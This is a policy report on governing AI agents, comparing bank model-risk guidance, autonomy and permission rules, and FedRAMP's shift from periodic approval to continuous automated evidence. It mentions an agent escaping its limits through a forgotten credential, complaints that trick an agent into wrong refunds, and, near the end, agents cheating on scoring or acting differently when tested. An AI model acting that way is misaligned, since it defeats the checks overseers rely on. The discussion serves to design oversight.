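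The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the fifteen-year-old guidance on April 17. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. Footnote 3 of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving."

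There was a reasonable case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and one of its main checks compares those estimates with what later happened. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank can measure the error. The bank can't do the same for an agent that freezes a customer's account after reading three emails, because nobody learns what the customer would have done with the account open. But other parts of the guidance would transfer easily to agents, including the inventory, the independent challenge, the checks on vendors' products and the extra analysis when a bank puts a model to a new use.

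Under the same footnote, banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance excludes. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticize banks for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe or unsound practices.

By July the agencies were planning to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article from the consulting firm CRA. The OCC acted without waiting for a joint text. On November 4, less than seven months after the exclusion, its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use the technology.

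In that framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can use it to ask who can stop a payment agent, but a bank that answers poorly has not breached it.

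### Employers' policies after the pasting rule

Many employers wrote their first AI rules because staff were pasting confidential material into chatbots. In May 2023 Samsung barred employees from using generative AI tools on company devices after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. A rule against pasting is written for cases where a person selects the data and moves it, but an agent connected to an employee's mailbox fetches what it needs, so the employee may never paste anything.

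Even these limited policies were far from universal. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by uploading company information to public tools. The survey predates much of the spread of office agents, so it provides little evidence of how many policies now cover agents.

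Evidence from inside companies that develop or use AI has a similar limit. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Companies were adopting more guidelines and toolkits, but these often did not fit practitioners' products or workflows, and practitioners still lacked training and organizational support. The review relies heavily on self-reports. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore better evidence that everyday practice falls short of written policies than of how well any given policy works.

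The UK government's rules for its own staff show how an employer can revise a policy. Its June 2023 guidance to civil servants, which was largely about chatbots, barred them from entering classified or sensitive information and required them to check the tool's output. In January 2024 the government published a much longer Generative AI Framework with ten principles, one of which calls for meaningful human control at the right stage. In it, the government acknowledged that nobody can review each answer from a public chatbot before the user sees it, and told departments to build human control into other stages, such as testing. In February 2025 the government's AI Playbook extended the approach to AI in general.

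That revision removed a requirement that was impossible to meet, before agents made the problem common. Under it, the kitchen firm would have to test the tool beforehand and monitor it afterwards, instead of reading 3,000 emails a night. The principle settles where people should be involved, but the firm would still have to decide what the agent may do on its own.

The firm may already have some of those answers in its older policies. Most companies forbid employees to share passwords, which rules out logging an agent in under a manager's name. Many also limit how much an employee can spend without a second signature. Extending these rules to software would cover the refund agent better than adding a paragraph about agents to the chatbot policy.

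### Rules keyed to autonomy

A drafter can ask how much a tool does without a person instead of what kind of AI it contains. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The examples below apply them to the kitchen firm.

| Level | User's role | How the firm handles a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee writes the reply and asks the agent to look up the order |
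| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the employee whether to offer a refund or a replacement |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except at set points, such as a refund above €100 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything; the employee can watch and switch it off |

The 2023 email policy was written for a tool close to level 1, and the 2026 update moved the tool to level 5. A change-control clause requiring approval for any move to level 4 or 5 would have covered that update.

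Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let a weak one run unattended. This makes autonomy a convenient trigger, because the firm can usually read the level from the tool's settings without testing what the model can do. The level also stays the same when a better model arrives, unless somebody changes the settings.

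The settings can still misrepresent what people do. Suppose one complaint in twenty leads to a refund above €100. On a night with 3,000 complaints, the approver receives 150 requests, and spending two minutes on each would take five hours. NIST's August post compares the likely result to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one just to make them stop. If an employee clicks "allow" 150 times without reading, the agent is in practice operating at level 5 while its settings still describe level 4.

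Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have in a given environment. The certificate would also have to specify the agent's tools, since a level 4 agent that moves money may be much more dangerous than a level 5 agent that sorts spam.

### Rules keyed to permissions

A permission rule limits what the agent can reach or change, regardless of who is watching. The kitchen firm could let it issue refunds of up to €100 without approval, but 3,000 refunds of €100 in one night would cost €300,000. If the payment system, rather than the model, also enforces a total limit of €2,000 per night, the firm can't lose more than that to refunds in a night, however capable the model becomes.

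Such a limit does not ensure good decisions below the cap. The agent could send €2,000 to the wrong customers every night without exceeding its permissions. The limit also depends on the rest of the firm's security. NIST's post warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. If an administrator's password is stored in a configuration file, the agent may be able to bypass the cap.

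Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, combines the two approaches. The voluntary framework has four parts: organizations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users enough information and training to use it responsibly. The risk assessment covers what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomously it works. Organizations should then restrict the agent's tools and access, give it an identity they can trace to a responsible person or department, and require approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action.

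This fills most of the gaps in the 2023 standards, and it would have caught the kitchen firm's update on nearly every count. The confused deputy problem is harder to catch because an organization has to check the limits of the person making each request as well as the agent's own, and older payment software may not be able to do that.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

Equivalent guidance in the United States is still fragmented. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on February 17, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary.

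The identity project has made the most public progress. Comments on the concept paper closed on April 2, the August post drew on them, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. The project plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial technology. The first version will cover agents inside an organization but not those from untrusted outside sources. If a customer's shopping agent wrote to the kitchen firm's agent to demand a refund, the guide would help only with the firm's agent.

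Two documents from this autumn deal with security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including checking that an agent is contained before letting it resume work after an incident. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until December 18.

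NIST's project to write overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, comes closest to a usable list of requirements. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST plans five for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. When it last updated the project page, on October 20, it had posted a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for agents. Until one appears, security officers applying SP 800-53 to an agent have to choose and adapt the controls without a NIST overlay.

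## Fixed control lists and periodic approval in cloud security

US federal agencies have used SP 800-53 since 2005 to decide which safeguards an ordinary computer system needs. They do so under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which requires every agency to run a security program proportionate to its risks and to test all its systems at least once a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had agencies comply largely through "certification and accreditation," in which they documented each system's safeguards and an official approved the system for three years.

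Agencies then began to rent computing from cloud companies, and each could have assessed the same supplier separately. OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one assessment. The procedure described below is FedRAMP's Rev5 version, named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53.

### One control from selection to yearly review

Suppose a company sells an online tool for scheduling staff, and a federal agency wants to use it. The company rates how much harm would follow if the tool's data leaked, if someone altered it, or if the tool went down. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three sets the level for the whole system. If a leak of home addresses would do moderate harm and an outage little, the tool is a Moderate system. About 76% of the authorizations agencies were using in April 2023 were at this level, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report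 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

The level determines the baseline, the list of controls the company starts from. The FedRAMP figures below come from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*, and the NIST figures come from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*. Both sets of figures include "enhancements," which are stricter additions to a basic control.

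| Level | NIST baseline | FedRAMP baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 149 | 156 |
| Moderate | 287 | 323 |
| High | 370 | 410 |

Control AC-2, on managing user accounts, applies at every level. According to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, Moderate systems must also meet AC-2(3), on disabling accounts, and High systems must do both and monitor accounts for unusual use. AC-2(3) has blanks for time limits, such as how long an account can go unused before it is disabled (for example, 90 days). FedRAMP filled in most such blanks itself.

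The company may argue that a control doesn't apply to it, but NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) requires an organization to account for every control in its baseline and record its reasons for leaving any out.

The company next writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets each of the 323 controls. For AC-2(3), it might write that a script runs each night, disables any account unused for 90 days and alerts a named administrator. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who has been through the process, puts a typical Rev5 plan at 800 to more than 1,000 pages, or roughly three pages per control.

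An independent assessor, paid by the company, then tests whether the plan is accurate. The assessor might check the last login dates of a sample of accounts and find two contractors' accounts still open after 120 days without a login. The assessor records this in the assessment report, and the company adds it to a list of open weaknesses, each with a deadline for repair.

Finally, an agency official reads the package, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authority to operate. FedRAMP's staff also review the package, and other agencies can then rely on it when they issue their own approvals. Until 2024, a company could instead apply to a joint board of three departments.

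The assessor returns every year but tests only some of the controls. Under OMB's 2010 instructions for federal systems, agencies had to test some controls each year and all of them within three years, so a control could go two years without a test.

### What approval cost

GAO asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what they had spent. Nearly all the agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service they sponsored. Eight providers gave figures, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. These are rough numbers from a small sample, and the providers did not count the same things. One reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure.

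FedRAMP authorizations were taking over a year on average when OMB ordered an overhaul in July 2024, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the program (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by then it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, averaging under 50 a year for the last five. More than 75 others already had an agency's approval and were waiting for FedRAMP's review, a year and a half of work at that rate.

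The control list explains only part of this delay. Providers told GAO that agencies were reluctant to sponsor them, a problem that a shorter list would not have solved. They also said that officials left in the middle of reviews and that the joint board ignored one company's requests for an update for several months. In a September 2024 statement that FedRAMP (2025) later republished, Representative Nancy Mace blamed the administration for closing one route to authorization before it had a replacement.

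### Servers that stay put and services that don't

NIST states that its baselines assume, among other things, that information in a system is relatively persistent (useful for days or weeks), that the system is general-purpose, and that the organization has the staff and resources to carry out the controls. These assumptions fit a government department's own servers well. Administrators might install such a server, harden its settings and then change little except for scheduled updates, so an assessor's description from March would still be mostly right in November.

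The scheduling company may release new code every working day, or about 250 times between yearly assessments. Its software may also create and delete servers automatically as demand changes. Suppose a release in April moves administrators to a new login system that the nightly script does not check. The plan still describes the script, and the assessor's finding was correct in March, but nothing disables unused accounts any more. Teuscher complains more generally that static documents and annual assessments give a lagging picture of a cloud service's risk.

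The requirement itself makes as much sense for a cloud service as for an on-premises server, but the evidence and some of the fixed values went out of date. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), most of those values came from older standards that two departments had agreed before anyone in government used commercial cloud services. The fixed values also discouraged companies from doing better. If FedRAMP required something at least every 30 days, providers promised it every 30 days, even where their commercial product might do it daily. FedRAMP also concedes that some of its extra guidance led to worse security in modern systems. It was by then replacing the whole process, so it had a reason to judge the old one harshly, but it was also criticizing its own rules.

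Some companies responded by running a separate version for the government. Four providers told GAO that duplicating functions such as vulnerability management in both versions was costly and slow.

### When a patch costs a product its certificate

Federal encryption rules show how a fixed approval can discourage repairs. Federal systems must encrypt data with cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that does the encrypting) that a laboratory has tested against a standard called FIPS 140 and a government program has validated. The certificate applies only to the version the laboratory tested. If the vendor fixes a flaw in the module, it must go back to the program before it can claim that the fixed version is validated.

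Until the patched encryption module is validated, a cloud provider can install the patch and fall out of compliance, or stay certified and run encryption with a known flaw. The rule against unvalidated changes is sensible because a small programming error can ruin encryption without anyone noticing, but it applies equally to repairs. This conflict arises only when the flaw is in the module itself, since a provider can patch the surrounding software without affecting the certificate.

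The standard is also expensive to meet in the first place. Two of the providers in GAO's sample had to change how their services encrypted data to comply with the standard's current version, FIPS 140-3. As of January 2024, FedRAMP had drafted guidance on handling the requirements but could not say when it would publish it.

### The first attempts at continuous monitoring

Officials recognized the problem with periodic approval before FedRAMP existed. At an October 2009 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *More Security, Less Waste* (2010), Senator Thomas Carper put the cost of certification and accreditation at about $1.3 billion a year. The State Department had spent $133 million over six years to produce 95,000 pages covering 150 major systems, or nearly $890,000 per system. Route Fifty (2009) reported that John Streufert, the department's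 chief information security officer, thought much of the data was out of date by the time it was produced.

The State Department had begun to supplement these reports with automatic scans. Streufert (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Federal Information Security* that software checked every connected computer at least every 36 hours and scored each weakness from 0 to 10. Local teams removed the points by fixing the weakness, and managers received a letter grade each month. The total risk score fell by about 90% in a year.

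That result is impressive, but the department designed the score itself. The score counted weaknesses that a scanner can see, such as missing patches, and a team can lower it without getting better at noticing intruders. *Thoughts on New OMB FISMA Memo* (2010), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, made a similar objection to the government-wide reform that followed. It welcomed any change from the old system but warned that "control monitoring is not threat monitoring."

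The reform came in April 2010, when *FY 2010 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (Zients, Kundra and Schmidt, 2010) told agencies to leave behind "a culture of paperwork reports" and, from January 2011, to send security data every month through an online system called CyberScope. In 2011, NIST published SP 800-137, its guide to continuous monitoring. A draft had defined continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats," without setting an interval.

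The paperwork continued, partly because the same instructions required it. Zients and colleagues kept the yearly tests, the three-year authorization cycle and a signed letter from the head of each agency. Agencies could count monitoring results toward the yearly test, but officials still needed a complete package to sign. Each agency's inspector general also had to evaluate the certification process, so an agency that stopped producing the documents risked a bad review. FISMA did not require this much paperwork. Its requirement to test "no less than annually" allows daily testing, but many agencies treated the minimum as the norm, much as cloud companies later treated FedRAMP's 30 days.

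Many agencies also lacked the tools. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2010 Report to Congress* found that automated systems tracked vulnerabilities on about 51% of agencies' equipment, with individual agencies ranging from 6% to 100%. Other controls are hard to automate. For example, a scanner can detect an unused account but not whether a manager had a good reason to approve it.

Progress after that was slow. According to a later memo, OMB was still requiring agencies to write a monitoring strategy by February 2014. In 2019 GAO recommended that FedRAMP automate more of its own monitoring, and in January 2024 GAO reported that GSA had not fully done so. FedRAMP did not begin its redesign around automated evidence until 2025.

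### The case for a fixed list

Certification involved a lot of paperwork, but it gave the government basic information and protections it had lacked. OMB called compliance alone inadequate, but in the same report it credited the process with showing agencies what systems they had and setting a minimum level of protection for them. Former Representative Tom Davis, FISMA's principal author, told the Senate hearing that agencies "needed to walk before they could run," and even Streufert called the law a game-changing event.

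A list is predictable, so the scheduling company can read all 323 controls and estimate what they will cost before it writes any code. This matters a lot to a small business, which might not survive if an official changed their mind about what "adequate security" means.

Lists also make suppliers comparable, so agencies can share the work of assessing them. By April 2023 the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations for about 300 FedRAMP services, or about five agencies per service. Without a common list, each agency would have had less reason to trust another's assessment. The comparison is imperfect, though. Providers complained to GAO that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, which sometimes cost companies a lot of money.

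Auditing a single item, such as checking login dates against a 90-day limit, takes little time or expertise, but the assessor charged $367,000 to audit 323 items and the documents behind them. The saving comes when many customers rely on the same audit.

The advantage most relevant to AI is that a list is hard to weaken quietly. If the company wants to drop AC-2(3), it must write down why and have an official approve the reason. NIST submits proposed changes to the baselines for public review. A company held only to "appropriate" account management could relax its practice without outsiders noticing.

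The same openness makes a list slow to improve. NIST published its current baselines in October 2020, and FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023) announced the cloud versions in May 2023, 31 months later. Providers then needed time to switch. FedRAMP did use the revision to remove some controls, and it scored controls against a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained* counts 11 fewer controls at High and two fewer at Moderate, but 31 more at Low.

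### Did compliance reduce breaches?

The federal figures don't show whether checklists work. In fiscal year 2010 agencies largely complied with FISMA by the traditional measures, according to OMB, yet the number of federal security incidents rose by about 39%, as the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness noted in its summary of OMB's report. The number may have risen because attackers tried harder. Better compliance would also raise it, since one of the traditional measures was whether agencies reported their incidents. There was also no comparison group, because FISMA applied to every agency.

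The compliance scores were a poor measure. Gregory Wilshusen of GAO testified at the 2009 hearing that OMB's measures recorded whether an agency had put a control in place, not how well it worked. An agency that ran AC-2 badly could score the same as one that ran it well.

Some of the harm also came from people neglecting basic safeguards. Davis told the senators that most of the breaches in the headlines involved employees who ignored simple precautions, for example by losing a laptop. OMB wanted agencies to encrypt every portable computer, but in fiscal year 2010 they had encrypted only 54% of them. A thief could probably read the files on any of the others, and a more modern list of controls would not have prevented this.

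## Continuous evidence in place of periodic approval

In March 2025 FedRAMP launched 20x, its replacement for the Rev5 process. Under 20x, a company runs software that tests its safeguards every few days and shares the results with the agencies that use its service. This replaces the thousand-page plan in which the company used to describe those safeguards. FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification. According to Schellman (2026), a firm that assesses cloud providers, the old Low level has become Class B, Moderate has become Class C and High has become Class D. Class A is a new, lighter tier. The staff-scheduling tool from the previous section would be a Class C service.

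### Turning an indicator into a test

A Key Security Indicator briefly states a security capability that a company must demonstrate. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them under ten themes, from staff training to recovery planning. One indicator usually covers several older controls. Under "Automating Account Management," for example, companies must use automation to manage all accounts and their privileges securely. FedRAMP relates this indicator to ten SP 800-53 controls, including AC-2(3) on disabling accounts, but sets no 90-day limit or other number.

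FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* gives providers "intentionally vague" guidance on how to meet an indicator, because services differ so much. Each provider has to choose its own measures and defend them.

Suppose the scheduling tool runs on 60 servers. Under "Restricting Network Traffic," the company must keep reviewing whether the servers are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic." The company first decides what "appropriately" means for its service. The public may reach the web servers only through the usual port for encrypted web pages. Only the web servers may connect to the database, which holds employees' home addresses. No server may send data out except to three named services. Engineers write these limits into a configuration file.

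FedRAMP (2026) requires a Class C company to have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to explain the two kinds of evidence the program wants. Verification shows that the safeguard is in place, and validation shows that it works. The scheduling company could write one script for each. The first reads the live firewall settings on all 60 servers and compares them with the file. The second tries to connect to the database from outside and to send a harmless message from a web server to an unapproved address, and the check passes if both attempts fail.

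FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class C companies to check their machines at least every three days and everything else at least every three months. The scheduling company releases daily, so at most three releases go out between machine checks.

### Who sees the results and who checks them

The results go into a Security Decision Record, which replaces the system security plan. For each indicator, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) calls for a short explanation of the measures, how often they run and how the company knows they work. The company supplies one version for people and one that software can read. A Class C company adds a 30-day summary of each metric and up to a year of daily data. The scheduling company's daily data might show 60 of 60 servers passing on Monday and 59 on Tuesday.

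The company writes and runs these tests itself, so an independent assessor has to examine every indicator at least once a year. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures at a technical level, reading the underlying code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots. An application must also include the results of a status check on the service from the previous seven days. Companies can now apply without an agency sponsor, though each agency still decides whether to use the service.

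After a service is certified, agencies receive a summary report every three months. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the company to list changes, accepted weaknesses and security incidents, or to attest that it had no incidents to report. Agencies must review each report. FedRAMP advises companies to stagger their reports, because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm the people reading them. An agency that uses 40 services would receive 160 reports a year. The evidence may be only three days old, but the official who acts on it reviews each service four times a year.

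### When a check fails

On Tuesday an engineer opens the database to the internet to fix a fault and forgets to close it. Both scripts fail that night. FedRAMP treats the failure as a vulnerability, like a flaw in the code. Even an out-of-date statement in the Security Decision Record counts as a vulnerability.

The company rates the possible harm to agencies from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). A leak that would disrupt several agencies is an N4. If attackers can reach an N4 weakness from the internet and are likely to exploit it, FedRAMP recommends that a Class C company at least partly mitigate it within four days. The recommended time is eight days if the weakness is not reachable from the internet, and 64 days if exploitation is unlikely. Companies must follow the vulnerability rules from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027, but the repair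 times remain recommendations.

If somebody has copied the home addresses, the company also has a reportable incident. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* sets these deadlines for a first report to FedRAMP and the affected agencies:

| Impact rating | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| N2 | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
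| N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |

A company that does not promptly rate an incident must treat it as an N5. If FedRAMP finds that a company has no proper reporting procedure, it asks for a corrective action plan and gives the company three months, after which the company may lose its certification. FedRAMP's public marketplace has also had an "In Remediation" status for services since July 2026, according to the program log (FedRAMP, 2026).

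### What the pilots showed

FedRAMP tried the method on Low services first. The original list from FedRAMP (2025) had 51 requirements, called validations, and Teuscher reports that the aim was to automate checks for more than 80% of them. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies submitted 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025. FedRAMP (2025) announced the first four approvals in July. It had granted 13 by the end of September, and a government shutdown then interrupted its review of the remaining submissions.

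The second pilot tested Moderate services from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first approvals on March 6 and added six more by April 27. It opened Class C to ordinary applicants on August 31 and nine weeks later, on November 2, announced the first full certification.

Approvals had previously taken more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, but automation does not explain all of the improvement. Rev5 also became much faster in the same period. FedRAMP completed 131 Rev5 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, ten times as many as under 20x, and cut its final review to under 30 days. It did this by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog and no longer trying to eliminate every risk before an agency saw the package. The same change in attitude toward risk probably accounts for some of the time saved under 20x.

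The participants were also unusually well suited to the task. The largest group in the first pilot sold compliance software. The second pilot was open only to companies that had passed the first, AI services that had been given priority, and a few other critical products. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators improved security, but neither pilot's recap compares breaches under the two systems or gives the share of requirements that companies automated.

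Teuscher's 2025 field report describes the work from inside a company. One or two full-time engineers prepared the submission, using AI tools and material from earlier audits. They collected most of the evidence automatically and reported it through live dashboards. Teuscher advises companies to aim for an accurate picture of their risks rather than a perfect score. This is sensible, since a company that fears every failed check has a reason to write easy ones. But Teuscher led several of the submissions in the report and had earlier worked for a compliance-software vendor. Teuscher also credits 20x with saving time and money but gives no figure for either.

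### How often the rules themselves changed

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) lists nine versions of the indicators published between May and December 2025. Most made no material change, and one fixed errors from converting the text into a machine-readable format. The network-traffic indicator began as "Configure ALL information resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic." By December, companies had to persistently ensure that all their machines were configured that way. The current wording calls for persistent review of the machines instead and adds the word "appropriately." All three versions require much the same engineering, but the last gives a company more room to argue that it complies.

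The number of indicators also changed. It started at 51, was 63 when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*, and fell from 60 to 46 in the spring of 2026. That last cut removed fewer requirements than indicators. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) for the draft rules, ten indicators became ordinary certification rules, four on training merged into one, and the one on login security merged into another. More than 150 other rules apply alongside the indicators.

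In May 2026, FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) acknowledged "an absolute barrage of changes to the rules" over the previous year, on top of new terminology and two large pilots, and FedRAMP promised to stop. On June 24 it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which put its requirements in one authoritative set for the first time, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. The main dates come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) and, for 2028, from *Time for a Change*, an alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

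| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2026 | FedRAMP opens 20x applications for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory, with later dates for some of them |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 approvals end, and a new set of rules replaces this one |

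FedRAMP has mostly kept its promise so far. Its *Changelog* (2026) for the final rules lists twelve releases by December 1, nearly all of them corrections and clarifications. However, the October 8 release, which FedRAMP described as "typos and convenience only," turned the duty to supply historical metrics into a recommendation for Class B. The same release deleted an overlapping rule on metrics, so FedRAMP may have regarded the change as tidying up. Still, a Class B company may now leave out the daily record if it can justify doing so, and an agency that read only the summary would not have known about the change.

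### Fresh evidence about an old rule

FedRAMP 20x now combines continuous evidence with requirements whose wording stays fixed for two and a half years. The scheduling company, for example, tests its firewall every three days against a requirement that FedRAMP intends to leave unchanged until the end of 2028. FedRAMP had good reason to keep the wording fixed, because companies write software to produce the evidence and may have to rewrite it each time the wording changes.

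The sentence can last that long because it specifies a result and leaves the choice of technology to the company. If something better replaces firewalls, the company changes its scripts and FedRAMP doesn't have to rewrite the rule. But somebody has to judge whether the company's choices are good enough, and assessors in the second pilot told FedRAMP they were unsure how deeply to test.

However, a year of daily passes does not show that the indicator still describes a secure service. For AI, the gap between what the indicator measures and actual security could become large within one rule period. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 180-fold in 30 months. A limit on network traffic would probably still make sense then, but a specific capability test probably would not.

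### Objections from the cloud experience

Companies may improve their metrics instead of their security. They choose their own measures under 20x, and FedRAMP tells them they are competing with one another on their metrics. They also rate the impact of their own vulnerabilities. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud company Knox Systems, welcome the new vulnerability rules but object that a provider can still set this rating arbitrarily. If the scheduling company rated its open database an N2 instead of an N4, the recommended repair time would rise from four days to 48.

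FedRAMP relies partly on the yearly assessor, who can read the scripts and see whether they test anything difficult. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also warns that recklessly or deliberately dismissing weaknesses as unlikely to be exploited will count against a company's certification. But FedRAMP expects breaches to reveal careless ratings, which is late, and it depends on companies to report those breaches. When it proposed new incident rules, FedRAMP conceded that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident." It blamed broad and unclear procedures, which the new deadlines are meant to fix.

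Automated checks can also miss whatever nobody thought to measure. When the scheduling company moved to a new login system, for example, the nightly script would have kept reading the old one and reporting that no unused account was open. Two 20x requirements make such a gap easier to find. Companies must be able to generate an up-to-date inventory of all their resources automatically, which should include the new login system. They must also have a second checking method, which might not share the first one's blind spot, although an engineer who forgot the new system when writing one script could also forget it when writing the other.

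In 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency security directive systematically failed to reach cloud companies because the companies had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP (2026) now requires companies to receive and act on its messages, and it sends test messages to check that they do. This is simple to measure, but FedRAMP made it a rule only after the 2025 messages had failed.

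Small companies may struggle with the cost. At Class C, a company needs two automated checks for each of 46 indicators, or 92 in all, and still pays for a yearly assessment. FedRAMP found that experienced engineers led the most successful pilot teams. Teuscher's company needed one or two of them, and it already had earlier audits to draw on. At a firm of 15, that could be a tenth of the staff. But a small company no longer has to find a sponsor or write the long plan, and it can begin with Class A. It may also be able to sell the government its ordinary product instead of maintaining a separate version. Without cost figures from companies of different sizes, it is unknown whether the total is lower than under Rev5.

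### Which parts would work for AI agents

The second pilot was open to AI services that FedRAMP had prioritized, which have included ChatGPT since September 2025. Certification is evidence that such a service protects its servers, accounts and data, but none of the 46 indicators concerns whether a chatbot's answers are true or an agent's decisions are sound.

The method does transfer to the limits around an agent. FedRAMP's indicators on least privilege and on accounts used by software apply to an agent's account much as they do to any other. The kitchen-equipment firm could test its €2,000 nightly refund cap every day by having a script request a refund one euro over the cap in a copy of the payment system and confirming that the system refuses it. The firm could run similar tests to check that the stop button works, that every refund appears in the log and that the agent cannot open the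 personnel files.

These tests work because everybody knows the right answer beforehand. But to judge whether the agent should have refunded a particular customer, somebody would have to find out whether the mixer really arrived, and even then two experienced employees might disagree about what to offer. There is no settled automated test for such sound judgment, or for honesty.

The indicator on FedRAMP's list that comes closest to measuring judgment is "Reviewing Executive Support," which requires a company to show that its leaders back its security goals. It is the only indicator that FedRAMP does not link to any SP 800-53 control. A script can count the security meetings a chief executive attended, but it can't predict whether the chief executive would delay a profitable launch to fix a flaw. FedRAMP lets companies explain why a measure needs no automation, which seems right for executive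 support, but judgment is most of what a firm wants to know about an AI agent.

Frequent testing helps the kitchen firm less than the scheduling company, because the scheduling company can check all 60 of its servers, while the kitchen firm can only sample the messages that customers might send. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 contains a story that tricks the agent into a wrong refund. A test on 500 typical complaints would miss the problem about 61% of the time (0.999^500). On a night with 3,000 complaints, the agent would make about three such refunds. Repeating the test every night with the same 500 complaints would not much improve the odds of finding the problem.

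An agent may also do well on a test without doing the job well. METR's reviewers already have to check whether models cheat on the scoring, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a firewall. An agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could produce excellent daily data for a year even if it did its real work badly. The firm could reduce this risk by drawing evidence from real work, for example by having an employee investigate 20 randomly chosen refunds a day. Manual review is slower and more expensive than a script, and with so small a sample, a rare fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

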